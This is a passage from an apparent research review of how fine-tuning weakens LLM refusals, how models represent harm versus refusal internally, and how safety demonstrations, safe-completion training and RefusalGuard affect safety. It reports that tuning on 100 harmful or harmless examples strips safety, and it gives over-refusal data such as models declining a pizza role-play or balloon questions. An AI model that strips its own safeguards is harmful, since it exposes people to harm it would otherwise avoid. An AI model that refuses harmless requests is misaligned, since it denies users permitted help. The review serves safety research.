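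Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, found a similar pattern after training six models on 100 harmful examples. Their probes still ranked most harmful requests above harmless ones, but the original threshold was often nearly useless, classifying at most 60% of requests correctly in 49 of 72 measurements. The two kinds of request were almost as separable in base models without safety training (AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.94) as in safety-trained models (0.95 to 0.98). A simple method based on word counts reached about 0.84. Much of the signal that survives tuning therefore comes from pretraining, and some of it may reflect vocabulary.

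Cao and colleagues do not claim that the change at the end of the template causes models to comply. The model computes its first word from the state there, so a model that begins its answers differently will also have a different state at that position, at least in the last layers. Two findings suggest that the change reflects more than different first words, though neither rules out a common cause. The models that kept refusing and those that didn't began to diverge 30% to 69% of the way through the layers, well before the output. The signal also fell early in training. After 25 of the 200 steps, median retention was already down to 0.50, while compliance had risen only 9 of its eventual 22 points.

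### From recognising harm to refusing

If base models already detect harm, safety training must add something else. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) looked for this addition in 18 pairs of base and instruct models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Each layer of these models has two modules that add to the internal state. The attention module brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes the state at each token separately.

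The researchers used probes to see how well each module's output revealed harm. To measure refusal, they treated the internal state partway through the model as if it were the final one, and calculated

refusal evidence = log (probability of refusal words / probability of compliance words).

The change in this score across a module measures how far the module pushes the model towards refusing. Subtracting the average change for harmless requests from the average change for harmful ones leaves the part that depends on whether the request is harmful.

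Probes detected harm better from attention outputs than from MLP outputs, especially in early layers. They could already detect it in the base models, and later training did not consistently improve this. The MLP modules' push towards refusal on harmful requests, however, increased in all 18 pairs of base and instruct models. The share of that push coming from the last quarter of the layers also rose, from a median of 23% in base models to 64% in instruct models.

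Weng and colleagues tested whether the two modules work together by running matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests and copying attention outputs from the harmful run into the harmless one. They then repeated this while resetting some later MLP outputs to their normal values. The table shows how many of 100 harmless requests each model refused.

| Model | Normal | Attention outputs copied | Later MLP outputs also reset |
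|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 14 | 58 | 16 |
| Qwen3 8B | 11 | 39 | 14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | 24 | 14 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 29 | 29 | 31 |

In the first three models, information about harm seems to pass from attention to later MLP modules, which turn it into a refusal. This account may not apply to every model, since Qwen3.5 9B didn't respond to the copying. The route is also broad. Resetting MLP modules in randomly chosen later layers removed 30% to 84% of the shift in refusal evidence, though resetting those in the layers the researchers had selected always removed more.

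The instruct models had been through safety training, so the comparison doesn't show the effect of tuning only on helpful answers. Such tuning gives the model no refusals to copy, so it probably wouldn't strengthen the MLP modules' contribution to refusal.

### Undoing refusal with 100 harmless examples

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues asked why refusal is much easier to damage than other skills. They fully fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on 100 Alpaca examples for five passes. For science questions and news recall, they first trained the models on the skill being tested to make the comparison with refusal fairer.

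| Test | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | 6.2% | 75.4% | 7.3% | 63.6% |
| General knowledge | 68.6% | 55.0% | 74.3% | 69.7% |
| Science questions | 90.9% | 77.4% | 96.1% | 91.4% |
| Recall of news (score out of 100) | 46.2 | 39.8 | 39.4 | 37.9 |

Refusal declined most, but Llama's other abilities also declined noticeably. On the general knowledge test, where guessing scores 25%, Llama lost almost a third of its advantage over guessing. The tuning method also made a large difference. With LoRA, Llama's harmful compliance was only 2.4% after tuning on 100 examples, but it reached 44.8% with 5,000.

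Their explanation relies on how sensitive a model's answers are to small changes in its parameters. Let *g* be the gradient of the log-probability of a particular answer. A small parameter change *δ* alters that log-probability by about *g* · *δ*. Averaging the square of this over many requests gives

average of (*g* · *δ*)² = *δ*ᵀ*Fδ*,

where *F*, called the Fisher matrix, is the average of *gg*ᵀ. The largest eigenvalue of *F* shows how strongly the answers react in the most sensitive direction.

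Guo and colleagues estimated *F* for refusals and for correct answers to science questions. In the starting model, the most sensitive directions accounted for 49% of the measured sensitivity of refusals, compared with 27% for science answers. Safety training then made refusals roughly a hundred times less sensitive in most layers. After tuning on 100 harmless examples, their sensitivity rose again in the last layers. In the final MLP module, it rose by a factor of 11.2, compared with 1.2 for science answers. They concluded that refusal depends on a narrow route through the last layers that ordinary updates easily disturb, while other skills rely on a wider range of directions.

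Some of these numbers have simpler explanations. Refusals tend to use the same few phrases, so their gradients should point in similar directions whether or not the model has a fragile route for refusing. Gradients are also smaller for answers that are already very likely. Safety training makes refusals likely and harmless tuning makes them unlikely, so sensitivity would fall and then rise even if it played no part in the damage. But that wouldn't explain why sensitivity rose only in the last layers and kept falling in the middle ones.

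The researchers also copied internal states from the safe model into the tuned one at the position where the answer begins. Copying the state after the final layer restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusal words over compliance words. A high figure is expected here, because the final state almost completely determines the next word, and copying it nearly amounts to copying the safe model's choice.

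Copying from earlier layers is more informative. There the effect was smaller and grew with depth, which fits a change that builds up through the later layers. Lee and colleagues ran a similar test after harmful training, but copied the state at every token. The layer from which they could restore at least half of the possible refusals was between about halfway and four fifths of the way through, depending on the model. Yet when they repeated the training with all layers up to that point fixed, refusal still almost disappeared, so a repair that works at one layer doesn't show that the damage can only happen there.

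### Forgetting, conflict or a weak link

The 2023 study of Alpaca and Dolly proposed two explanations, forgetting and a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. Newer research adds a third, that the link between recognising harm and refusing is weak and easily disturbed.

Forgetting what is harmful is now the least likely main explanation. If the models were forgetting, the signal at the request should fade as compliance rises, and in Cao and colleagues' models it didn't. The drop to 0.84 on requests from other sources could still reflect some forgetting. A model might also forget to refuse while still recognising harm, but that is hard to distinguish from a weak link between recognising harm and refusing.

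After Guo and colleagues tuned a model on 100 harmless examples, just 10 safety examples brought its compliance with harmful requests back to 0%. This suggests that the model didn't have to relearn what to refuse from scratch, which counts against the idea that tuning had made it forget. However, they rechecked the model's skills with question-answering tests, which wouldn't reveal whether it had started refusing harmless requests too.

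The other argument that the models recognise harm is that starting their replies with "I'm sorry" cut harmful compliance from 85.7% to 34.9% in one model and from 59.6% to 2.1% in another, without any new training. But Qi and colleagues got the same effect in base models. The effect shows that models continue a refusal once it has begun. It would also show that they recognise harm only if the opening changed their answers to harmful requests much more than their answers to harmless ones.

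The evidence that conflict with safety training explains the change is mixed. Guo and colleagues' models still became far more compliant when the tuning data left out the examples that oppose safety training most, in one case more than after tuning on random examples. Strong conflict is therefore unnecessary, but a milder form could remain in any dataset of helpful answers, since all such answers make the openings of refusals less likely. Both this explanation and a weak link could be true. Mild conflict would explain why tuning makes refusal less likely, and a weak link would explain why refusal weakens before other abilities do.

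A weak link between harmfulness and refusal fits the measurements best, and some attempts to strengthen it have improved safety. Qi and colleagues made refusals hold up better under further training by limiting how much that training could change the first few tokens of a response. *HARC* (2026) reports safer models after training that ties the harmfulness and refusal directions together. In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026), restoring the original refusal direction in a Llama 2 model tuned on medical data lowered one automated attack's success rate from 31% to 4%. But that model already refused direct harmful requests, so the experiment shows better resistance to attacks and doesn't show that the method recovers lost refusals.

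The harmfulness signal may also be less useful than it seems. Zhao and colleagues used it to build a detector that identified 75% of one group of persuasive harmful prompts to Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for a separate safety model. But *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) found that such detectors did no better than the model's own refusals at the same rate of false alarms. If that holds generally, it may be too strong to say that the probes detect the model "recognising harm".

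A more direct test would be to ask tuned models whether each request could cause harm, then compare their answers with how they respond to the request itself. Models that had forgotten which requests are harmful would misjudge the ones they now follow, while models with a weak link between recognizing harm and refusing would judge those requests correctly and still help.

To test whether this internal change causes compliance, researchers could restore the original middle-layer state at the end of the template and let the tuned model write its full reply. If the change is the cause, the model should again refuse harmful requests without refusing more harmless ones. To test for conflict, they could tune copies of a model on two sets of answers to the same harmless requests. Both sets would be equally far from the model's own style, but training on one would reduce the probability of refusal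 openings more. If conflict contributes to compliance, that set should weaken refusals of harmful requests more.

The missing experiment for helpful-only tuning is simpler. Researchers would apply the same probes to a base model before and after tuning it on hand-written answers that include no refusals. Cao and colleagues instead began with models that had already learned to refuse, and Weng and colleagues compared base models with finished assistants. If the weak-link explanation carries over, the signal at the request should stay about the same, while any tendency to refuse that the model picked up in pretraining should shrink at the end of the template.

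## What refusals among the demonstrations do

Adding a few hundred safety demonstrations to helpful-only data is enough to make a model refuse most direct requests for harm. Too many, or badly worded ones, make it refuse harmless requests as well. Later tuning on ordinary answers can undo much of the benefit.

### The 2023 experiment

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues tuned three base models, LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B, on 20,000 general demonstrations from Alpaca plus between 0 and 2,000 safety demonstrations. To make the safety demonstrations, they took 2,000 questions that crowdworkers had used to provoke bad behaviour from Anthropic's models. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo, rather than people, turn the questions into instructions and write safe answers, most of which were refusals. They then reviewed the answers by hand.

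The researchers read LLaMA 7B's replies to 50 malicious instructions and found that, without safety demonstrations, 44 were unsafe. For larger tests, they trained a classifier on crowdworkers' ratings of harm. Harm scores began to fall with only 100 safety demonstrations and fell substantially with 500 to 1,000, or 2.4% to 4.8% of the training data. The other two base models gave similar results.

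The classifier had been trained only on attempts to provoke harmful replies, so it also rated ordinary helpful answers as harmful. The researchers trained a second version with 2,000 harmless examples added. The results followed the same pattern with this version and with OpenAI's moderation tool.

Adding safety demonstrations did not measurably reduce the models' abilities. Scores on three question-answering tests moved by less than one percentage point, whatever the amount of safety data. LLaMA 7B won 30% of comparisons against an older OpenAI model when trained without safety demonstrations, and 31% to 34% when trained with them.

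The model trained with 2,000 safety demonstrations was needlessly cautious on more than half of 50 harmless prompts from an early version of XSTest, such as a question about where to shoot a photo. Bianchi and colleagues suspected that the training data had too few harmless prompts like these. If nearly every training request that mentions shooting gets a refusal, a model can fit the data equally well by refusing whenever the word appears or by refusing when somebody might get hurt.

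### Opinions, questions and instructions

The same study reworded instructions on harmful subjects as questions about the model's opinion. For example, an instruction to write a reason why violence against women is a migrants' issue became a question about whether the model thought it was. The models gave much safer replies to the questions. Even the model tuned without safety demonstrations rejected such claims when asked for its opinion, but argued for them when instructed to.

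The model did what the user asked both times, although Bianchi and colleagues treated its responses as a sign of inconsistent beliefs. Disagreement is a likely answer to a question about an opinion, and an instruction to argue calls for an argument. The model could already produce the objection but had not learned to treat it as a reason to decline, which fits the weak link between recognising harm and refusing. However, all the opinion questions began with "Do you think that", so the result may depend partly on that phrase.

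The researchers also trained some models to refuse the original questions, such as how to break into a house, instead of the instructions made from them, such as writing a step-by-step guide to breaking in. These models followed harmful instructions more often than models trained to refuse the instructions. Training on an even mixture of questions and instructions worked about as well as training on instructions alone.

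This suggests that a model learns to refuse certain forms of request as well as certain subjects. Refusal carried over poorly, but the models trained on questions still had fairly low harm scores, so some of it did carry over. An and colleagues' models saw no requests in training and still learned to refuse mainly harmful ones, so a model must learn more than form. The practical lesson for people who write safety demonstrations is to vary how they phrase the requests.

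### A hundred thousand safety examples

Meta used hand-written safety demonstrations to train its 2023 chat models. According to *Llama 2* (2023), trained annotators invented prompts that might provoke unsafe behaviour, then wrote a safe and helpful response to each. The guidelines told them to address any immediate danger first, then explain the risks, then offer further information if possible. After a few thousand demonstrations, the model's safe responses were often more detailed than the average annotator's, so Meta stopped collecting them and switched to preference training.

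Meta then tested the effect of much more safety data by training six versions of the model on the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness examples, plus anywhere from none to all of about 100,000 safety examples. Most of the safety examples can't have been hand-written demonstrations, because Meta had collected only a few thousand of those. As the amount of safety data increased, average safety scores rose significantly, the worst replies gradually disappeared, and average helpfulness stayed about the same.

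As Meta added safety data, the model wrongly refused more harmless prompts, but this was not visible in its average helpfulness. The rate of false refusals rose from 15% to 27% on 210 harmless prompts chosen to look harmful, and from 0.006% to 0.05% (from one refusal to eight) on ordinary prompts. Harmless prompts that look harmful can therefore account for most false refusals even if they are rare. If they made up 1% of a million harmless requests, the model trained on all the safety data would wrongly refuse about 2,700 of them and about 500 of the other 990,000 requests.

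One of the report's examples illustrates these averages. When asked to play a woman with strong opinions about pizza, the models trained on up to half of the safety data defended Chicago pizza. The model trained on all of it declined, on the grounds that such opinions were inappropriate in a professional setting. From the model with half of the data to the model with all of it, the helpfulness score for this reply fell from 0.81 to 0.04 while the safety score rose from 0.44 to 0.70, so the refusal would count as an improvement if only safety were measured.

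Over-refusal sometimes replaced an answer that was already wrong. One prompt asked what "sex in a pan", a dessert, tastes like. The model trained without safety data described a spicy Thai dish with meat or fish, and the model trained with all the safety data warned against sexual activity with pans.

Meta also had the model write some of its own safety training data. Meta put an instruction to be safe and responsible in front of a harmful prompt, then trained the model to give the resulting answer without that instruction. Adding the instruction could make a good answer worse. When asked whether the Republican Party's elephant means that its members are fat and lazy, the model gave a correct account of the cartoonist who introduced the symbol, but with the safety instruction it gave a vague lecture on stereotypes. Meta therefore kept a new answer only if its safety model scored it higher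 than the old one.

### How the wording of refusals matters

Both 2023 studies varied the amount of safety data, whereas Kim and Kim kept the amount constant and changed the answers. They tuned four base models on 1,024 ordinary demonstrations and 256 harmful requests from the *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* data. They split each answer to a harmful request into a stock refusal, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and an explanation of what was wrong with the request. A larger Llama model rewrote the answers to move or remove either part.

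The table shows the share of requests that Llama 3.1 8B complied with after tuning. The first two columns use harmful requests, so lower is better. The last two use harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so higher is better.

| Safety answers used in training | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct | Harmless XSTest prompts | OKTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then explanation | 2% | 2% | 39% | 41% |
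| Explanation, then stock refusal | 2% | 4% | 60% | 54% |
| Stock refusal only | 3% | 2% | 48% | 44% |
| Explanation only | 2% | 6% | 71% | 60% |
| Explanation that names the requested act | 4% | 5% | 80% | 72% |

After training on safety demonstrations with the usual kind of answer, the model helped with only 39% of the harmless XSTest prompts, refusing, for instance, to explain how to blow up a balloon. With explanations that named the act in question instead, it helped with 80%, and its compliance with harmful requests rose by only two or three percentage points. The balance between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones therefore depends on the content of the safety demonstrations as well as their number.

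But in the same comparison, Mistral 7B's rate of compliance with harmful requests rose from 1% to 6% on AdvBench and from 0% to 8% on MaliciousInstruct. The high rates of over-refusal may also be partly due to the training mixture, since safety demonstrations made up a fifth of the data, about twice the largest share in the 2023 experiment. The judge also counted partial or overly cautious answers to harmless requests as failures to comply.

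Kim and Kim also tested why stock refusals cause over-refusal. When they began each explanation with "Thank you for asking!" instead of a refusal, Llama still complied with only 44% of the harmless XSTest prompts. Repeating any fixed opening in the safety answers seems to increase over-refusal, even if the opening doesn't mention refusing. Using 15 differently worded refusals instead of one raised compliance from 39% to 55%, well below the 71% for explanations alone.

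In another test, the demonstrations included a stock refusal only when the harmful request contained a particular word. When that word was "shoot", compliance with harmless prompts containing "shoot" fell from 88% to 72%. When the refusals were paired with other words, compliance with those prompts stayed between 88% and 90%. This is direct evidence that a model can associate refusal with a word, though each figure comes from only 50 prompts.

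### What OpenAI trains instead of flat refusals

Some companies have also moved away from flat refusals. In August 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5 with a method it calls safe completion. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem this method was meant to solve, using two requests for the same technical details about setting off fireworks from a distance. OpenAI's earlier o3 model, trained to refuse, answered in full when the request read like an engineering exercise but refused when the wording sounded more suspicious. Given the engineering version, GPT-5 withheld the details and suggested consulting safety standards, the manufacturer's data and a licensed professional.

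The training still starts with demonstrations, but a model writes them. It receives a request and OpenAI's written policy, reasons about the policy and answers. Another model removes unsafe answers, and OpenAI trains on the rest without including the policy. The answers come in three kinds: a full answer to a harmless request, general guidance without operational detail on a restricted subject, and a refusal with a brief reason and safer alternatives.

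Reinforcement learning then gives each answer a reward of

*r* = *h* × *s*,

where *h* is helpfulness and *s* is safety, both from 0 to 1. A complete answer to a dangerous request might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. If a flat refusal scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, it earns 0.1, while an equally safe reply with useful alternatives might earn 0.6. Because the scores multiply, no amount of helpfulness can make up for a severely unsafe answer. In 2022, OpenAI had told the contractors who produced InstructGPT's training data to put helpfulness first.

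Yuan and colleagues compared safe-completion training with refusal training in two otherwise similar models. On 2,000 prompts related to illegal behaviour, human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies as safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. The safe-completion model also gave a third fewer replies that the reviewers rated as clearly unsafe. They found its reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model's in 30%.

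In automated grading, helpfulness rose most on malicious requests, by more than one point on a four-point scale. Much of that gain comes from the scale, on which a flat refusal scores 1 and general safety advice scores 2. The human comparisons are better evidence because the reviewers chose between replies without using that scale. On malicious requests about illegal activity, the safe-completion model was slightly less safe by the automated measure, although its unsafe replies tended to be less severe. OpenAI tested its own method on prompts from ChatGPT users, so the requests were realistic, but nobody outside the company ran the comparison.

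OpenAI also sets out how its models should treat harmful requests in its Model Spec, which it calls its formal framework for model behaviour (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) told models to follow instructions except in categories that require "refusal or safe completion". It described harmful instructions as particularly difficult because empowering the user and preventing harm conflict directly.

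Anthropic seems to have taken a similar approach. According to Yuan and colleagues, Anthropic's February 2025 report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet describes preferring more helpful replies among those that comply with its policy. *ALTSTEER* (2026), by contrast, proposes a method that keeps a model's decision to refuse but steers the reply towards explanations and constructive alternatives.

### Do explanations last longer than refusals?

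The main objection to adding refusals is that they change the model only superficially, so later tuning removes their effect. Benign fine-tuning often weakens refusals, even when a company has trained them in carefully. Refusals that include an explanation might last longer than stock phrases, since they draw on more of what a model has learned.

In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) tuned three base models on 9,000 ordinary demonstrations and 1,000 harmful requests paired with safe answers. For some models the safe answers were fixed refusals, for others they were the usual answers of a finished chat model, and for others they were explanations of why the request was harmful. The researchers then tuned all the models further on 10,000 ordinary demonstrations. The table shows the share of replies to AdvBench that a judge rated at least 3 out of 5 for harm,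 before and after the second round of tuning.

| Model | Fixed refusals | Chat model's usual answers | Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49.3%, 74.8% | 46.5%, 63.8% | 28.8%, 58.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.9%, 86.5% | 18.3%, 73.2% | 10.5%, 70.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.9%, 79.8% | 37.7%, 68.7% | 35.1%, 60.6% |

Models trained with explanations were the safest at both stages, but every model lost much of its safety in the second round. The advantage of explanations after that round came partly from a safer starting point. Qwen's share of harmful replies rose more with explanations (30 percentage points) than with fixed refusals (26 points). But all three models kept a larger proportion of their original share of safe replies with explanations (33% to 61%) than with fixed refusals (18% to 50%).

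The advantage also appeared after tuning on school mathematics. Llama's refusal rate fell from 67.7% to 34.2% when it had learned explanations and from 60.6% to 16.2% when it had learned fixed refusals.

Zhang and colleagues think fixed refusals are fragile because they lie far from what the model would otherwise write. They measured this with perplexity, calculated from the probabilities that the original base model gives to the tokens in a reply:

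perplexity = exp[−(1/*n*) Σ log *p*(token)],

where *n* is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 38 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 38 equally likely tokens. For Llama, the figure was 38.4 after training on fixed refusals and 3.6 after training on explanations.

Lower perplexity generally went with a smaller loss of safety, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.67 within each model but only 0.28 across all the models. Perplexity reflects the same idea of distance that helps explain why tuning on a model's own answers does less damage, and it is also only a partial explanation. The researchers recommend using perplexity only for a first comparison of training answers, not as a replacement for safety tests.

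In a separate check, the researchers trained a model to answer harmful requests with either a fixed refusal or a fixed sentence on an unrelated subject. It learned both almost perfectly within about 100 steps, and also used them on harmful requests it hadn't seen. Learning a stock refusal may therefore involve little more than learning when to recite a particular string.

Explanations did not reduce over-refusal here. Llama refused 9.6% of harmless XSTest prompts after training on explanations and 9.2% after training on fixed refusals. Kim and Kim did find a reduction, but their model refused or hedged on most of those prompts after standard safety training, which left far more room for improvement. The newer study also used a smaller share of safety demonstrations (10% of the data instead of 20%), and its judge did not check for partial compliance.

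The problem also affects preference training. The researchers gave a Mistral chat model preference training for safety, after which only 0.1% of its replies to AdvBench were harmful. That rose to 75% after tuning on ordinary demonstrations. When the preferred answers were more natural and helpful, the figure after tuning was still 71%.

### Three ways to make refusals last

The simplest reply to the objection is to include safety demonstrations in every later round of training. A few hundred worked well in the 2023 experiment, and Guo and colleagues needed only 10 to restore refusals after harmless tuning had removed them. These results are good evidence that a small amount of safety data can establish or restore refusal, but weaker evidence that mixing such data into later tuning will preserve it. Zhang and colleagues write that safety data do not reliably do so, but their second round contained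 none, so their experiment doesn't test the remedy. Adding safety demonstrations repeatedly also requires watching for over-refusal and including both questions and instructions.

Another option is to limit what later training can change. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, keep a safety-trained model's parameters fixed and learn small edits to its internal states for the new task. Before training, they identify a small set of directions in those states that are linked to refusal. They then add a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

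penalty = *λ* × average of ‖*P*(*h*′ − *h*)‖².

*h* is an internal state before an edit, and *h*′ is the state after it. *P* keeps only the part of the edit that lies along the refusal directions, and *λ* sets how strongly the method discourages that part. The model can still change freely in other directions. The table compares this method with ordinary LoRA tuning of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on three harmless datasets.

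| Tuning data | Harmful compliance, LoRA | Harmful compliance, RefusalGuard | Task accuracy, LoRA | Task accuracy, RefusalGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 36.0% | 3.5% | 81.0% | 79.3% |
| Medical questions | 35.0% | 4.0% | 79.2% | 77.5% |
| General instructions | 37.0% | 4.8% | 82.7% | 80.4% |

RefusalGuard kept harmful compliance on AdvBench below 5%, though accuracy was about two points lower. The comparison with LoRA can't show on its own that the penalty was responsible, because LoRA changes parameters while RefusalGuard edits internal states. But Asif and Amiri also varied the penalty's weight, *λ*, and their results suggest that the penalty does protect refusal. The attack success rate was 41% with no penalty and 12% with *λ* at 0.1, while task performance fell only from 78.1% to 77.2%.

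The result comes from a single paper. The researchers did not compare RefusalGuard with keeping safety demonstrations in the harmless data, which would be easier for most developers. Their tests also included no harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, so they could have missed over-refusal in the tuned models. A method that preserves a model's tendency to refuse would presumably preserve its over-refusal too.

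Developers can also put refusals and explanations of harm into the pretraining text. In Maini and colleagues' experiments, this roughly halved harmful compliance after tuning on mathematics, but the models were small, so the effect on much larger ones is uncertain. A company that tunes somebody else's finished model can't do this, but it can add safety demonstrations and, if it has access to the model's internal states, limit what its tuning changes.
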